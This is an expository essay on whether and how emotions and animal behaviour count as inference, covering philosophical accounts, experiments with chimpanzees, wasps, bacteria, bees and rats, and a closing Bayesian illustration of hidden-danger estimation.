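Melis has a related worry that without the taking condition, inference may become something that merely happens to people. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum partly accept this. They say that you can choose what to think about and how closely to attend to it, but that the structure of your mind determines the step from premises to conclusion. They find it hard to imagine someone who attends to "if p then q" and to "p" and simply decides not to conclude q. Their definition leaves open whether the thinker follows the rule or only a part of her mind does.

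In *Inference and Consciousness*, a collection edited by Anders Nes and Timothy Chan, Kirk Ludwig and Wade Munroe argue that this question can't be left open. They say that an inference needs someone to take the step and that a part of a brain can't act, so they would call what happens there a computation that resembles inference. Siegel avoids most of this difficulty by limiting her account to steps that affect the person's own rational standing. You may not know why you think the clerk is kind, but on her account you are still the one who has judged well or badly.

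The continuum therefore partly answers the charge about association, but not Bello's objection. A wide definition can still help scientists compare vision, animal learning and human thought, but we can't use it to determine whether a given process is something the person does.

### What an emotion would need

Suppose a man notices that his manager's door has been closed for three days and begins to dread losing his job. The four accounts would require different things of the process that leads to his dread.

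- For Siegel, the dread would have to be a response to what he has noticed, so that weak evidence would make the dread itself less reasonable, whether or not he knew what had prompted it.
- For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, he would have to move from one sentence-like state to another by a built-in rule of logic, so the dread would need to include something like the thought that he will lose his job.
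- For Buckner, he would have to judge the situation to be like others that threatened what he wants, in respects that matter to his reasons for acting, and have some control over that judgement.
- For Laukaityte and Colombo, he or some part of him would have to move from representations of the office to a further representation, in a way that we could assess by how well it serves someone in his position.

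The second requirement looks the hardest to meet, because feelings don't obviously have parts as sentences do. Srećković argues that they have something similar. Fear of a bear has an object, the bear, and an evaluation of it as bad to some degree, much as a sentence has a subject and a predicate. The parts can recombine. You can feel good about one person and bad about another, change how you feel about either, or feel bad about feeling good. Srećković thinks this is enough structure for at least some kinds of inference.

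A feeling may be enough for a premise or a conclusion, but modus ponens also needs a conditional premise. A feeling that a dog is bad doesn't by itself represent the dog as harmless if it is tied up. The conditional would have to come from another thought, or the inference would have to be of a kind that doesn't use conditionals. Even a feeling with the right structure might have been triggered rather than inferred, just as a sentence can come to mind through association.

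Siegel's requirement is easier for emotions to meet. She points out that someone can leave a conversation indignant, and confident that the indignation is justified, without being able to say what caused it. Like the judgement about the clerk, the indignation may or may not fit the situation. Siegel describes such emotions as analogous to inferences made without self-awareness and puts both in a wider family of rational responses, but she doesn't call the emotions inferences.

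## Deciding by function or by outward signs, with animals as the test

What makes a process reasoning is a separate question from how anyone can tell that it is reasoning. The two are easy to confuse when the reasoner is an animal that can't explain its choices. A definition of inference answers the first question, but it doesn't explain how to find out whether a chimpanzee or a wasp makes any inferences. Outward signs can be evidence of reasoning without being what makes a process reasoning, just as a wedding ring is a good sign that someone is married but isn't what makes them married. An actor can wear a ring on stage, and a married surgeon may leave hers at home.

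### What markers can settle

Markers such as an active brain region or success at a puzzle help with the second question. Researchers can't easily use them to answer the first, because they have to calibrate a marker on cases that already count as reasoning on other grounds.

One reply is that people can identify something by its markers before they understand it. They recognised gold by its colour, weight and softness long before chemists discovered that gold atoms have 79 protons. Research on animal minds sometimes begins the same way. In 1988 Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne collected reports of primates that seemed to deceive one another, using "deception" in its everyday human sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews thinks such words are a useful way to start grouping behaviour, provided researchers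 revise the groups as evidence comes in. Barton and Barrett are less hopeful, and in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* they blame vague, human-centred concepts for comparative psychologists' endless disputes about criteria.

Even if Andrews is right, the markers are not conclusive. Pyrite is yellow and shiny like gold, but once chemists knew what gold was, they could explain why pyrite isn't gold.

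The clearest examples of reasoning are human, so researchers tend to choose markers that fit humans. If biologists had studied only birds and taken feathers as the marker of a wing, they would have missed the wings of bats and insects. A bat's wing is supported by long fingers, a bird's evolved from a forelimb, and an insect's grows out of its hard outer covering, but all three produce lift. Similarly, if reasoning were defined by activity in the prefrontal cortex, no insect could reason, because insects don't have one.

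Researchers may also compare animals with an idealized human who is cleverer than any real person, a mistake that Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". Melis discusses the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and have to turn over the ones that could show that a rule is false. When the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, most people choose the wrong cards. When the rule is that a sealed letter has a 50-lire stamp on it, most choose correctly, although the two rules have the same logical form. A psychologist who expected animals to reason equally well about every subject would be holding them to a standard that most people don't meet.

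In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, Figdor (2022) proposes that scientists sort mental abilities by evolutionary descent, as biologists sort body parts. Humans would then no longer be the standard, but this wouldn't settle which abilities are reasoning, because related species can use an inherited part differently, as bats and humans do with their fingers.

### Stored answers and revealing mistakes

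Two people can behave the same way when only one of them is reasoning. This counts against a bolder defence of markers, which could say that reasoning is nothing more than a pattern of behaviour. Suppose a customer wants seven stamps at 38 cents each. One clerk multiplies and asks for $2.66. Another reads the same amount off a printed chart. As long as the chart covers every order, the clerks give the same answers, although only the first has worked anything out.

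The philosopher Ned Block took this idea to an extreme in 1981 by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every turn a conversation of limited length could take. Nobody could build it, because it would need too many entries. But it would converse as well as a person only by looking up stored replies, and Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

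A functional criterion can fail here too. If "what a process does with information" means only which answers it gives to which questions, then reading the chart counts as reasoning. The criterion has to cover the steps between question and answer. The first clerk combines separate pieces of knowledge, so if the price rises to 39 cents, she needs only that new fact to work out the price of any order, while the second clerk needs a new chart. An animal could have something like a chart in its head, since evolution or long training might supply a separate response for each common situation.

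Mistakes can also show which clerk is which. If the first forgets to carry the 5, she asks for $2.16. If the second's finger slips by a row, he asks for $2.28, the price of six stamps. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, recommend looking for such evidence in animals. Several mental processes can produce the same behaviour, so a test that records only whether an animal succeeds leaves too many explanations open. In signature testing, researchers also look at errors, limits and biases. A signature is any pattern that narrows down the possible explanations, and the more it rules out, the stronger it is.

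The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a computer model, built by Peter Battaglia and colleagues, of how people judge physical scenes, such as whether a tower of blocks will fall. The model reproduced people's illusions and biases as well as their correct predictions. This is stronger evidence that people run a rough simulation of physics in their heads than a match with their correct predictions alone would be.

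Signatures are better markers than success. They can show that an animal's mind works like a particular model, but someone still has to decide whether a process of that kind is reasoning. Researchers who look only for human errors will miss an animal that reasons in its own way. It is fairer to work out which mistakes each possible process would cause, as with the two clerks, and then see which ones the animal makes.

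### Why signs of sentience are not signs of reasoning

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. Scientists don't agree on what produces it, so they rely on markers. In a 2021 review for the British government, Jonathan Birch and colleagues used eight criteria to assess octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The criteria include whether an animal has pain receptors connected to brain regions that combine information, whether it protects an injury, and whether painkillers change its response.

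How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Boiling animals that can suffer is much worse than taking needless care with animals that can't. Birch has therefore proposed requiring only one credible indicator of sentience in at least one species of an order (a large biological group, such as the one that contains crabs and lobsters). Michael Woodruff thinks this requirement is too weak and wants many more independent indicators. Rachael Brown thinks it is sometimes too strict, because several weak signs can together suggest sentience even when none is statistically convincing alone.

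There can be evidence of feeling without evidence of inference, and the reverse. A toddler who burns a finger and cries has shown that it hurts, but not that she has concluded anything. The people in Reverberi's experiment seem to have taken a logical step from something they never consciously saw. It may be right to treat a crab as if it could suffer even when the evidence is thin, because the alternative risks cruelty, but there is no similar reason to credit it with inference on thin evidence.

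Some behaviour is relevant both to whether an animal has feelings and to whether it reasons. Hermit crabs that receive an electric shock inside their shell are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one. This is some evidence that the shock is unpleasant and doesn't just trigger a reflex. It doesn't show whether the crab reasons, because that depends on how the crab combines the shock with the quality of the shell.

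### Choosing between cups

The best-known test of inference in animals uses two cups. In the version that Josep Call published in 2004, an experimenter hides food in one of the cups behind a screen, removes the screen, and shows the animal that one cup is empty. Apes, several kinds of monkey, dogs, ravens and grey parrots have all chosen the other cup. Their choice fits what logicians call a disjunctive syllogism: the food is in A or B; it isn't in A; so it is in B.

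Mody and Carey (2016), in *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood*, describe three ways to succeed:

- The animal works through the syllogism. When it sees that A is empty, it becomes certain that the food is in B.
- The animal thinks "maybe A, maybe B" without connecting the two. When it sees that A is empty, it tries B because the food might be there, but it is no surer of B than before.
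- The animal has no view about where the food is. It avoids the empty cup and goes to the only other one.

Mody and Carey say that all three strategies involve reasoning, because each uses some representation of the scene and generates new information. This functional criterion is generous. Yet they also say that the second strategy produces no new conclusion, and it is hard to see what new information the third produces.

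Researchers have ruled out the third strategy for some animals. In one design, an experimenter puts a different food in each of two containers, secretly removes one of the foods, then shows it to the animal. Some apes and parrots reliably pick the container that still has food. They never see an empty container, so they must have worked out which one is empty.

Separating the first two strategies is harder. In 2001 Call and Malinda Carpenter hid a reward in one of three tubes and let chimpanzees and 2.5-year-old children look inside before choosing. On some trials they looked into the two empty tubes first, and could then have worked out that the reward was in the third. The chimpanzees chose the third tube without looking on only 14% of these trials, and the children on 5%. In another experiment, dogs and older children searched behind three screens. After finding nothing behind the first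 two, the children sped up on their way to the third, as if they knew where the reward was, while the dogs slowed down.

But someone who looks into the last tube may still have inferred what is in it. A man who has worked out that his keys must be in his coat may still pat the pocket before he leaves the house. Melis makes the more general point that certainty and deduction are different. A mathematician can deduce a result through a long proof and still be unsure of it, while nearly everyone is sure that the sun will rise tomorrow without deducing it.

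Mody and Carey's four-cup game is another way to test whether a child reasons by exclusion or only avoids the empty cup. The experimenter hides one sticker in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, then shows that A is empty. B must therefore contain a sticker, while C and D each have a 50% chance. A child who reasons by exclusion should choose B. A child who only avoids the empty cup should choose B about 33% of the time, as often as C or D. Because that child will still find a sticker on about two-thirds of trials (1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 50% ≈ 67%), researchers have to measure how often children choose B, not how often they find a sticker.

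Children aged three to five passed this test, but 2.5-year-olds did not. Children as young as 23 months had consistently chosen correctly when there were only two containers, so Mody and Carey suggest that the younger children may have used a simpler strategy there. But a child could also solve the four-cup game with a simpler strategy, by avoiding the empty cup and then staying with the pair that the experimenter has just touched. *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism* adds evidence from a different game, in which 73 three-year-olds reliably chose a gumball machine that had to produce the gumball they wanted over one that only might.

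Engelmann and colleagues (2022) gave 16 chimpanzees games with two, three and four cups. With two cups, the animals chose correctly on 95% of trials. In the three-cup game, the experimenter hid one piece of apple in a single cup and another in one of a pair of cups. The single cup was certain to contain food, but the chimpanzees chose it only 51% of the time. In the four-cup game, they chose the correct cup more often than in a control condition. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that non-deductive explanations fit their results best.

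Melis thinks the three-cup result is weak evidence against deduction. The chimpanzees saw no empty cup, so they had nothing to exclude. They had to compare a certain reward with an uncertain one, which apes sometimes find difficult even when the chances are 100% and 50%. Melis also questions why Engelmann and colleagues compared the chimpanzees' 51% success rate with a chance level of 50%. That baseline would be right for an animal that first picked a side at random, but an animal that picked one of the three cups at random would choose correctly only 33% of the time, less often than the chimpanzees did.

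A later experiment is more favourable to chimpanzees. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let them pick a cup, then offered to exchange it for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they had not seen where the food went, which suggests that they treated their choice as a guess. They also adjusted their behaviour when they learned what was in the cup they had not chosen. That is hard to explain if they thought about each cup separately, because information about one then shouldn't affect their confidence in the other.

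### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Someone who reasons well should also give up a conclusion when its support fails. In *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (*Science*, 2025), Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees do this. They worked at a sanctuary in Uganda with groups of 15 to 23 animals, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025). In each of five experiments, the chimpanzees looked for food in boxes or similar containers.

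1. The chimpanzees got a clue about one box and made a choice. They then got a clue about the other box and could choose again. A view of the food through a window was a strong clue, and a rattle was a weak one. The animals switched more often when the first clue was the weak one.
2. The second experiment had the same structure. A rattle could also be the strong clue, when the weak one was a trail of crumbs.
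3. The chimpanzees had a strong clue about one box, a weak clue about another and none about a third. When the experimenter took away the box with the strong clue, they chose the one with the weak clue.
4. After the first clues, the chimpanzees heard either the same rattle again or the sound of another piece of food dropping into the box. The new sound was more likely to change their minds.
5. The chimpanzees chose a box because of a clue, and the experimenter then showed that the clue was misleading. For instance, the experimenter took a stone out of a box that had rattled. The chimpanzees tended to switch to the other box.

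Across the experiments, they made the rational choice two or three times as often as the alternative.

An animal could pass the first two experiments just by following the best clue so far, if it trusted sight over sound and sound over crumbs. Engelmann, one of Schleihauf's co-authors, told Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, that many other animals would probably pass them. In the fourth experiment, the chimpanzees might have ignored the repeated rattle because they had got used to it, not because they realised that it added no new information.

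The fifth, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), is the most informative. This conference abstract describes a test of this kind with 22 chimpanzees. As a control, the experimenter sometimes took a leaf out of the rattling box instead of a stone. A leaf isn't food either, but it can't explain the rattle. The chimpanzees switched more often after the stone, so they weren't just disappointed to see something inedible. In a visual version, they thought they saw food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a picture of an apple or a clear screen. They switched more often after the picture. This is weaker evidence, since an animal that went by its latest look would also leave a box in which it could no longer see real food.

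The abstract also describes an experiment in which a chimpanzee and a competitor chose different locations. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. The statistical support was much weaker for this result. If there were no real difference, a result at least this large would occur about 4% of the time.

Engelmann thinks that chimpanzees must reflect on their evidence to behave like this. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* offers some support. When apes got conflicting clues of equal strength, they looked for more information, starting where they had first believed the food to be. But Melis's idea of unreflective reasoning suggests a more modest explanation. A chimpanzee could think that the rattle came from food, see the stone, and then think that the rattle came from the stone, all without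 thinking about evidence or beliefs.

Whether or not the chimpanzees reflect, they come close to meeting a demanding functional criterion because they change their conclusion when the support for it changes. This change is better evidence of inference than choosing the right cup. It would still not be inference in Boghossian's sense unless the animal could take responsibility for its conclusion, which these experiments don't test.

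In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Christopher Krupenye, a researcher who did not take part in the *Science* study, says the results suggest chimpanzees aren't driven only by "simple, emotional responses". He assumes that a simple emotional response would not follow the evidence in the same way. The experimenters measured which box the animals chose but not how they felt about it, so a chimpanzee's excitement about the first box may have faded along with its belief when it saw the stone.

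### Wasps that seem to put colours in order

If Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cleo, then Ann is taller than Cleo. Psychologists call this transitive inference, and *Popperian Dogs* describes how they test it without words. Researchers trained squirrel monkeys on four pairs of stimuli, rewarding A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. They then offered B and D together for the first time, and the monkeys almost always chose B. B and D had each been the right choice in one pair and the wrong choice in another, so the monkeys could not have chosen B by remembering which of the two was usually right.

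In 2019 Elizabeth Tibbetts and colleagues reported a similar result in two species of paper wasp. They trained the wasps on pairs of colours in which one colour was safe and the other came with an electric shock. When the wasps later had to choose between colours B and D, they chose B more often. Paper wasps live in groups with a hierarchy, so being able to rank things could be useful to them. Honeybees had failed a similar test in 2004, apparently because they couldn't remember all the pairs.

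A preference for B has at least two simpler explanations. First, B appeared alongside A, which was always safe, and D appeared alongside E, which never was, so the animal may have come to associate B partly with A's safety and D partly with E's danger. Second, the animal may have received more shocks from colour D than from colour B. It can quickly learn to prefer A to B because A is never dangerous, but it may take longer to learn to prefer C to D because C is sometimes dangerous too, and it would choose D by mistake more often in the meantime.

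Researchers could test the second explanation by giving wasps many extra trials with D and E, so that D was safe far more often than B. A wasp that kept a running score for each colour should then start to prefer D, while one that had put the colours in order should still choose B. The wasps' preference for B doesn't by itself show which method they use.

### A bacterium that finds food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no nervous system, but it can find its way towards food. It alternates between swimming in a fairly straight line and tumbling, which points it in a new direction at random. When the concentration of a nutrient is rising, it tumbles less often, so it tends to keep swimming towards the source.

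To do this, the cell has to compare the current nutrient concentration with the recent one. Receptors on its surface bind the nutrient and, through a chain of proteins, make tumbling less likely. Meanwhile, enzymes slowly add small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which brings the rate of tumbling back to normal. Because the tags lag a few seconds behind changes in concentration, they record what it recently was. The cell keeps swimming when its receptors bind more nutrient than the tags have adjusted for.

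Whether this is inference depends heavily on the criterion:

| Criterion | Does the bacterium pass? |
|---|---|
| Activity in a brain region linked to reasoning | No, it has no brain |
| Behaviour that uses information to reach a goal | Yes |
| Boghossian: taking premises to support a conclusion | No, it has no view about what supports what |
| Siegel: a response that affects how reasonable a belief is | No, it has no beliefs to assess |
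| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum: logical rules and sentence-like thoughts | No, the tags don't have parts like those of a sentence |
| Buckner: judging similarity, with some control | Probably not, since nothing suggests control over the comparison |
| Laukaityte and Colombo: a useful step between representations | Yes, if the tags are representations |

The last case depends on what a representation is. The tags vary with the past concentration, and the cell uses them to guide its movement. The cell can also go wrong. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. Some philosophers treat the possibility of error as a sign of representation. Others would say that the chemical just happens to fit the receptor.

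According to Scientific American, an amoeba that follows chemical signals to food is also acting rationally "in some sense". If rationality requires only that, many emotional responses easily qualify, but so does the behaviour of single cells. The chimpanzee that saw the stone went further by no longer relying on a clue once it had another explanation for that clue. The bacterium does nothing like this when it compares two concentrations.

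### Agitated honeybees

Anxious people tend to expect the worst when a situation is unclear. Researchers use this tendency, called judgement bias, to look for emotion in animals. In 2011 Melissa Bateson and colleagues tested for it in honeybees. They trained the bees to expect sugar after one mixture of two odours and bitter quinine after another. Bees extend their mouthparts when they expect sugar. The researchers then shook some of the bees hard for a minute, to imitate an attack on the hive, and gave them mixtures between the two they knew.

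The shaken bees were more likely to hold back, mainly from mixtures similar to the one that had signaled quinine. They also had lower levels of dopamine, serotonin and octopamine, which are chemical messengers in the insect nervous system. Bateson and colleagues argued that honeybees could be regarded as having emotions.

The same behaviour also looks like a decision under uncertainty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bee gains 1 point from sugar and loses 1 point from quinine. It should respond to an odour if the chance of sugar is above 50%, so it should respond to a new mixture that has a 60% chance of signalling sugar. Shaking could make the bee hold back in two ways. It could lower the bee's estimate of the chance of sugar from 60% to 40%. It could also make a bad outcome matter more, so that the bee loses 3 points from quinine and should respond only if the chance of sugar is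 above 75%. Either change might be sensible after an attack, and the researchers would see the same behaviour in both cases.

The bee's behaviour can be evidence of both emotion and reasoning without showing that they are the same thing, just as one brain region can be active in two different processes. The bee might have an emotional state that changes how it decides, or the change in how it decides might be part of the emotion. The bee might also become more cautious without having any emotion.

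Researchers could test whether shaking makes bees cautious about many unrelated choices. If it did, that would suggest a general state like a mood, not just a new estimate of what one odour means. They could also give some shaken bees signs that the danger had passed. If those bees became less cautious sooner than the others, their state would be responding to evidence about danger. If both groups stayed cautious for just as long, it would look more like an alarm that takes time to wear off.

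## Fear that is inferred and never directly learned

After a dog bites a child in the street, she may avoid the park where she used to see it, although nothing bad has ever happened to her there. She seems to have inferred that the park is dangerous because the dog is dangerous and goes to the park. Psychologists study fears like this in rats with a procedure called sensory preconditioning, which has three stages:

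1. The rat hears a sound and then sees a light, several times. Neither matters to it yet.
2. A day later, the rat sees the light without the sound and gets a brief electric shock to its feet each time.
3. The researchers play the sound alone.

Rats tend to freeze, a common sign of fear, when they hear the sound, although it has never come with a shock. In *Integration of sensory and fear memories in the rat medial temporal lobe*, Wong, Thomas and colleagues (2025) compared rats that saw the light immediately after the sound with rats that got the two several minutes apart. Both groups later froze about equally to the light, but the first group froze much more to the sound. Those rats must have learned that the sound and the light went together, because a general fear of any signal in a place where they had received shocks would have affected both groups.

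Researchers sometimes use "inferred" for something simpler. In *Learned and inferred valence arise from interactions between stable and dynamic subnetworks* (2026), Normandin, Ogallar and colleagues gave mice shocks with a 15 kHz tone but not with a 3 kHz tone. The mice later froze to an 11 kHz tone, which they had not heard in training. The journal's editors judged that the claims about inference went beyond the data, and a reviewer suggested that the mice might have treated the new tone as similar to the one paired with shock. Sensory preconditioning is a better test of inference because it can use a sound and a light, which are not similar in that way.

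### A separate pathway for indirect fear

Xiaowei Gu and Joshua Johansen, neuroscientists at the RIKEN research institute in Japan, looked for the brain circuit behind this kind of fear in a 2025 *Nature* study. Gu (2024) had already reported the main results to the project's funder in *Neural mechanism underlying cognitive operations in emotional learning systems*. Male and female rats learned to link a sound with an image, and then the image with an unpleasant event. The report doesn't give the number of rats or describe the control groups, so it is hard to tell from the report how strong the results are.

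The experiment focused on the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an upper part of the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and its connection to the amygdala. Gu followed individual cells there for days using calcium imaging, in which cells glow when active because calcium flows into them, and also used optogenetics, which switches chosen cells on or off with light.

After the first stage, the overall activity of the prefrontal cells had not changed. But some cells that responded to both the sound and the image had become more responsive, which Gu calls tagging. When the image was later paired with the unpleasant event, these tagged cells became linked to that event too. These results count against the idea that the region keeps a general record of which things occur together. Gu suggests that other regions store the link between sound and image, and that the prefrontal region uses it only when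 something important depends on it.

The prefrontal cells that send signals to the amygdala were more selective, responding more strongly to the sound after the unpleasant experience but not to the image. When Gu silenced their connection to the amygdala during the test, the rats stopped showing fear of the sound but still showed fear of the image. So the silencing had not simply calmed the rats or made them unable to react, and the two fears do not depend on this connection in the same way.

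Finally, Gu played the sound repeatedly with no bad consequences. The rats lost their fear of the sound but kept their fear of the image, and the activity of the prefrontal cells changed to match. The two fears therefore can't be a single memory that the rat keeps or loses as a whole.

These results show that the brain handles the two fears differently, but not when the rat connects the sound with the unpleasant event. We therefore can't tell from them whether the rat infers anything when it hears the sound.

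### When the rat makes the connection

Suppose a man assaults a woman, and she later fears his friend, who was not there. This could happen in two ways. When she meets the friend, she might think of the attacker and then remember the assault. Or the attacker might have reminded her of his friend during the assault, so that she began to fear the friend then. In the second case, she can fear the friend when she meets him without thinking of the attacker.

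Leir and Gardner (2025), in *Integrating past experiences*, describe the same two explanations for the rats' fear of the sound. In chaining, the rat hears the sound at the test, thinks of the light, and then recalls the shock. In mediated learning, the light makes the rat think of the sound during the second stage, and the absent sound becomes associated with the shock. The rat is then already afraid of the sound at the test and doesn't need to infer anything.

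Gu's findings don't rule out mediated learning. The tagged cells seem to fit it rather well, because they became linked to the unpleasant event during the second stage. The loss of fear after repeated harmless sounds fits either explanation, since the rat might have stopped expecting the image after the sound, or a direct association between the sound and the event might have weakened.

Wong and colleagues tested the two explanations by varying how many times the rats experienced the sound and light together in the first stage. Just before the second stage, they blocked receptors that cells need for learning in the perirhinal cortex, a region that stores the link between sound and light. In rats given 8 pairings, this reduced later fear of the sound but not of the light. In rats given 32 pairings, it had no detectable effect on fear of either.

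They then interrupted communication between the perirhinal cortex and the amygdala. To do this, they destroyed the perirhinal cortex on one side of the brain and temporarily silenced the amygdala on the other, so that neither side had both regions working. For comparison, other rats had the damage and the silencing on the same side, which left the opposite side intact. The effect on fear of the sound depended on the timing:

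| Sound–light pairings | Communication interrupted before the shocks | Communication interrupted before the test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Less fear of the sound | No detectable effect |
| 32 | No detectable effect | Less fear of the sound |

The simplest reading is that rats with little training form the association during the shocks, while rats with more training put the two memories together at the test. Wong and colleagues think this is because the rats learn the order of events. At first, the sound and the light each remind them of the other. After many pairings, they have learned that the light follows the sound and that nothing follows the light, so the light no longer reminds them of the sound. The researchers haven't yet tested this explanation by reversing the order of the sound and light. They also ran the 8-pairing and 32-pairing versions as separate experiments with only 8 to 12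 rats in each group, so they could have missed smaller effects.

Wong, Killcross and colleagues (2026), in *The basolateral amygdala complex and perirhinal cortex represent focal and peripheral states*, found stronger evidence for mediated learning. They blocked learning in the amygdala during the second stage, and the rats later froze less to the light but no less to the sound. If the sound frightened them only by making them think of the light, weakening their fear of the light should also have weakened their fear of the sound.

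An older test is to show the light many times without a shock before playing the sound. Chaining predicts that this will reduce fear of the sound, while mediated learning predicts that it won't. The review *Higher-Order Conditioning* reports that this does not always reduce the response to the first stimulus, but at least one fear experiment found that it did.

Experiments with flavours also suggest that chaining is not the whole explanation. Rats drink flavour A mixed with X, and flavour B mixed with Y, and then X makes them ill. Later they drink less of an A–X mixture than of a B–X mixture. According to *Mediated configural learning in rats*, this is evidence against chaining, because both mixtures contain X, which should remind the rats of the illness directly. Perhaps X brought the whole A–X mixture to mind when the rats became ill, and they learned to avoid that mixture.

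So rats appear to use both methods, and researchers can't assume that a rat in the third stage is making an inference. *How common is a common error term* also cites a review that found evidence for both, possibly depending on how researchers train and test the animals.

The 2026 experiments also show that a separate brain pathway is not a sign of inference. In one, the rats first had the usual sound–light pairings. The next day they heard the sound, then saw the light, then got a shock. The sound now came a few seconds before every shock, so the rats could learn to fear it without inferring anything. They still needed the receptors in the perirhinal cortex, and not those in the amygdala. When the sound was new, they needed the receptors in the amygdala instead. Which region's receptors they need seems to depend on whether the sound is familiar and on what comes between the sound and the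 shock.

Mice may show something similar. *The anterior insular cortex mediates higher-order threat learning and memory* (Namkung, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that certain cells running from the insula to the amygdala are essential when there is a gap between a signal and an unpleasant event, but not when the event follows immediately. Remembering a signal for a few seconds is harder than reacting to it at once, but it isn't inference. Gu's separate pathway could also reflect something other than inference, such as the need to retrieve an older memory.

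### Rats that expect food

Even if a rat chains its memories together at the test, it may only be associating, as when "salt" makes someone think of pepper and then of sneezing. Researchers have looked more closely at what the animal expects by using food instead of shocks in the procedure.

In this version, rats hear sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D. B then comes with food and D does not. In the test, the rats spend more time at the food cup when they hear A than when they hear C, although neither has come with food.

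In *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference in a sensory preconditioning task* (2018), Sadacca, Wied and colleagues recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of 21 rats. Cells in this region, at the bottom of the frontal lobes above the eyes, had begun to reflect the pairs of sounds before there was any food, although many researchers had thought that the region's main job was to represent value. Across 266 cells, the responses to two sounds from the same pair had a correlation of about 0.75, compared with about 0.2 for sounds from different pairs. At the final test, activity during A was most like activity during the part of B when food arrived, but only in rats that responded more to A than to C.

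That is roughly what one would expect if the rats were using A to predict food. But the same activity could appear if A had become associated with food during the second stage, so it doesn't show how the rats came to use A this way. Recordings also can't show whether the rats needed this activity.

Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive*, therefore silenced the region while the sounds played in the first stage. The 21 silenced rats learned normally to associate B with food, but at the test they did not respond more to A than to C. The 22 control rats did, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The region seems to help build the stored knowledge that rats later use. Earlier work from the same laboratory had found that rats also need it at the test. This does not necessarily mean that they make the inference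 then, because in the shock version rats need the perirhinal cortex at the test even after brief training, when they seem to have formed the association earlier.

Hart and colleagues also checked whether the rats' response depended on wanting the food. They made some of the control rats ill after they ate the pellets, then played A again. At first, these rats went to the food cup less than rats that had been ill at another time. They had not heard A between the illness and this test, so A could not have become unpleasant. They must have been responding to something about the food, and not just to a good feeling attached to A.

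Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, reached a similar conclusion in another way. Rats will usually press a lever to hear a sound that has come with food. In the first experiment, 22 rats heard sound A followed by sound B before learning that B came with food. They pressed for B but not for A, even though they later went to the food cup when they heard A. In a second experiment, rats learned that B came with food before they heard A followed by B, and these rats did press for A. Rats seem to work for a sound only if it has come with something that was already valuable to them.

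These two findings count against one kind of mediated learning, in which A picks up the value of the food while the rat is learning about B. A could still become associated with the food itself, including its taste and smell, which is another kind of mediated learning. Sharpe and colleagues accept that mediated learning is still possible. A chain of associations could also explain the effect of the illness, if A makes the rat think of B, then of food, then of being sick.

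We also don't know whether the results apply to fear. The rats trained with food heard each pair of sounds 12 times in all, which is closer to Wong and colleagues' brief training than to their extended training. The number of pairings at which rats switch methods may depend on the stimuli or on whether the outcome is good or bad.

### Johansen's proposal

In The Transmitter's *Why emotion research is stuck*, Johansen gives the example of a high school bully who once chased him down the street. Afterwards he dreaded seeing the bully in the hallways or at the skate park, and even felt anxious when he walked past the bully's house. He was more at ease in class, where teachers were present.

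Johansen thinks experiences like this depend on internal models, which are stored representations of how events are related. In this case, the model connected the house with the bully and included the fact that bullies behave differently around teachers. He proposes that researchers study emotion by finding out how brains build and use such models, whether or not the result is conscious.

He sees this as a way past a disagreement. Some neuroscientists study simple defensive reactions in animals, such as freezing after a tone that signals a shock. This lets them study brain circuits in detail, but it may miss much of what makes human emotion complicated. Some psychologists hold that emotions are conscious experiences that depend on complex concepts only humans have, so researchers can't test their theories in animals. Both groups could study internal models, because these are more abstract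 than simple associations but don't require consciousness or language.

Johansen points out that this approach has worked in other fields. Researchers have learned how the brain gets from edges and colours to whole objects without first explaining what it is like to see, and they have studied planning in animals without assuming that the animals deliberate consciously. He also hopes for better treatments. If a war veteran panics at fireworks at a local fair, the problem may be that her internal model doesn't represent the fair as safe, rather than that she has learned the wrong thing about loud bangs.

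This is a sensible research plan, but it doesn't settle what emotion is. If researchers agree to measure freezing and brain activity without asking whether the animal feels afraid, they may explain defensive behaviour that can occur without fear. Johansen himself says that these models may not produce feelings directly. The evidence for mediated learning is also a problem for the proposal, because his main laboratory example is sensory preconditioning. If a rat already fears the sound before the test, we can explain its fear without assuming that it uses a model during the test.

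### Estimating a hidden danger

The difference between the hallway and the classroom is an example of what computational researchers call hidden-state inference. The boy can't directly observe whether he is in danger, so he has to estimate it from what he can see and what he knows about the place.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. In the hallway, the boy starts with a 20% chance that the bully is going to attack him. The bully then walks towards him, which happens in 70% of dangerous settings and 10% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of danger is now:

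P(danger | approach) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 64%

In the classroom, with a teacher watching, he starts with a chance of only 2%. The bully walks towards him in the same way:

P(danger | approach) = (0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.014 / 0.112 = 12.5%

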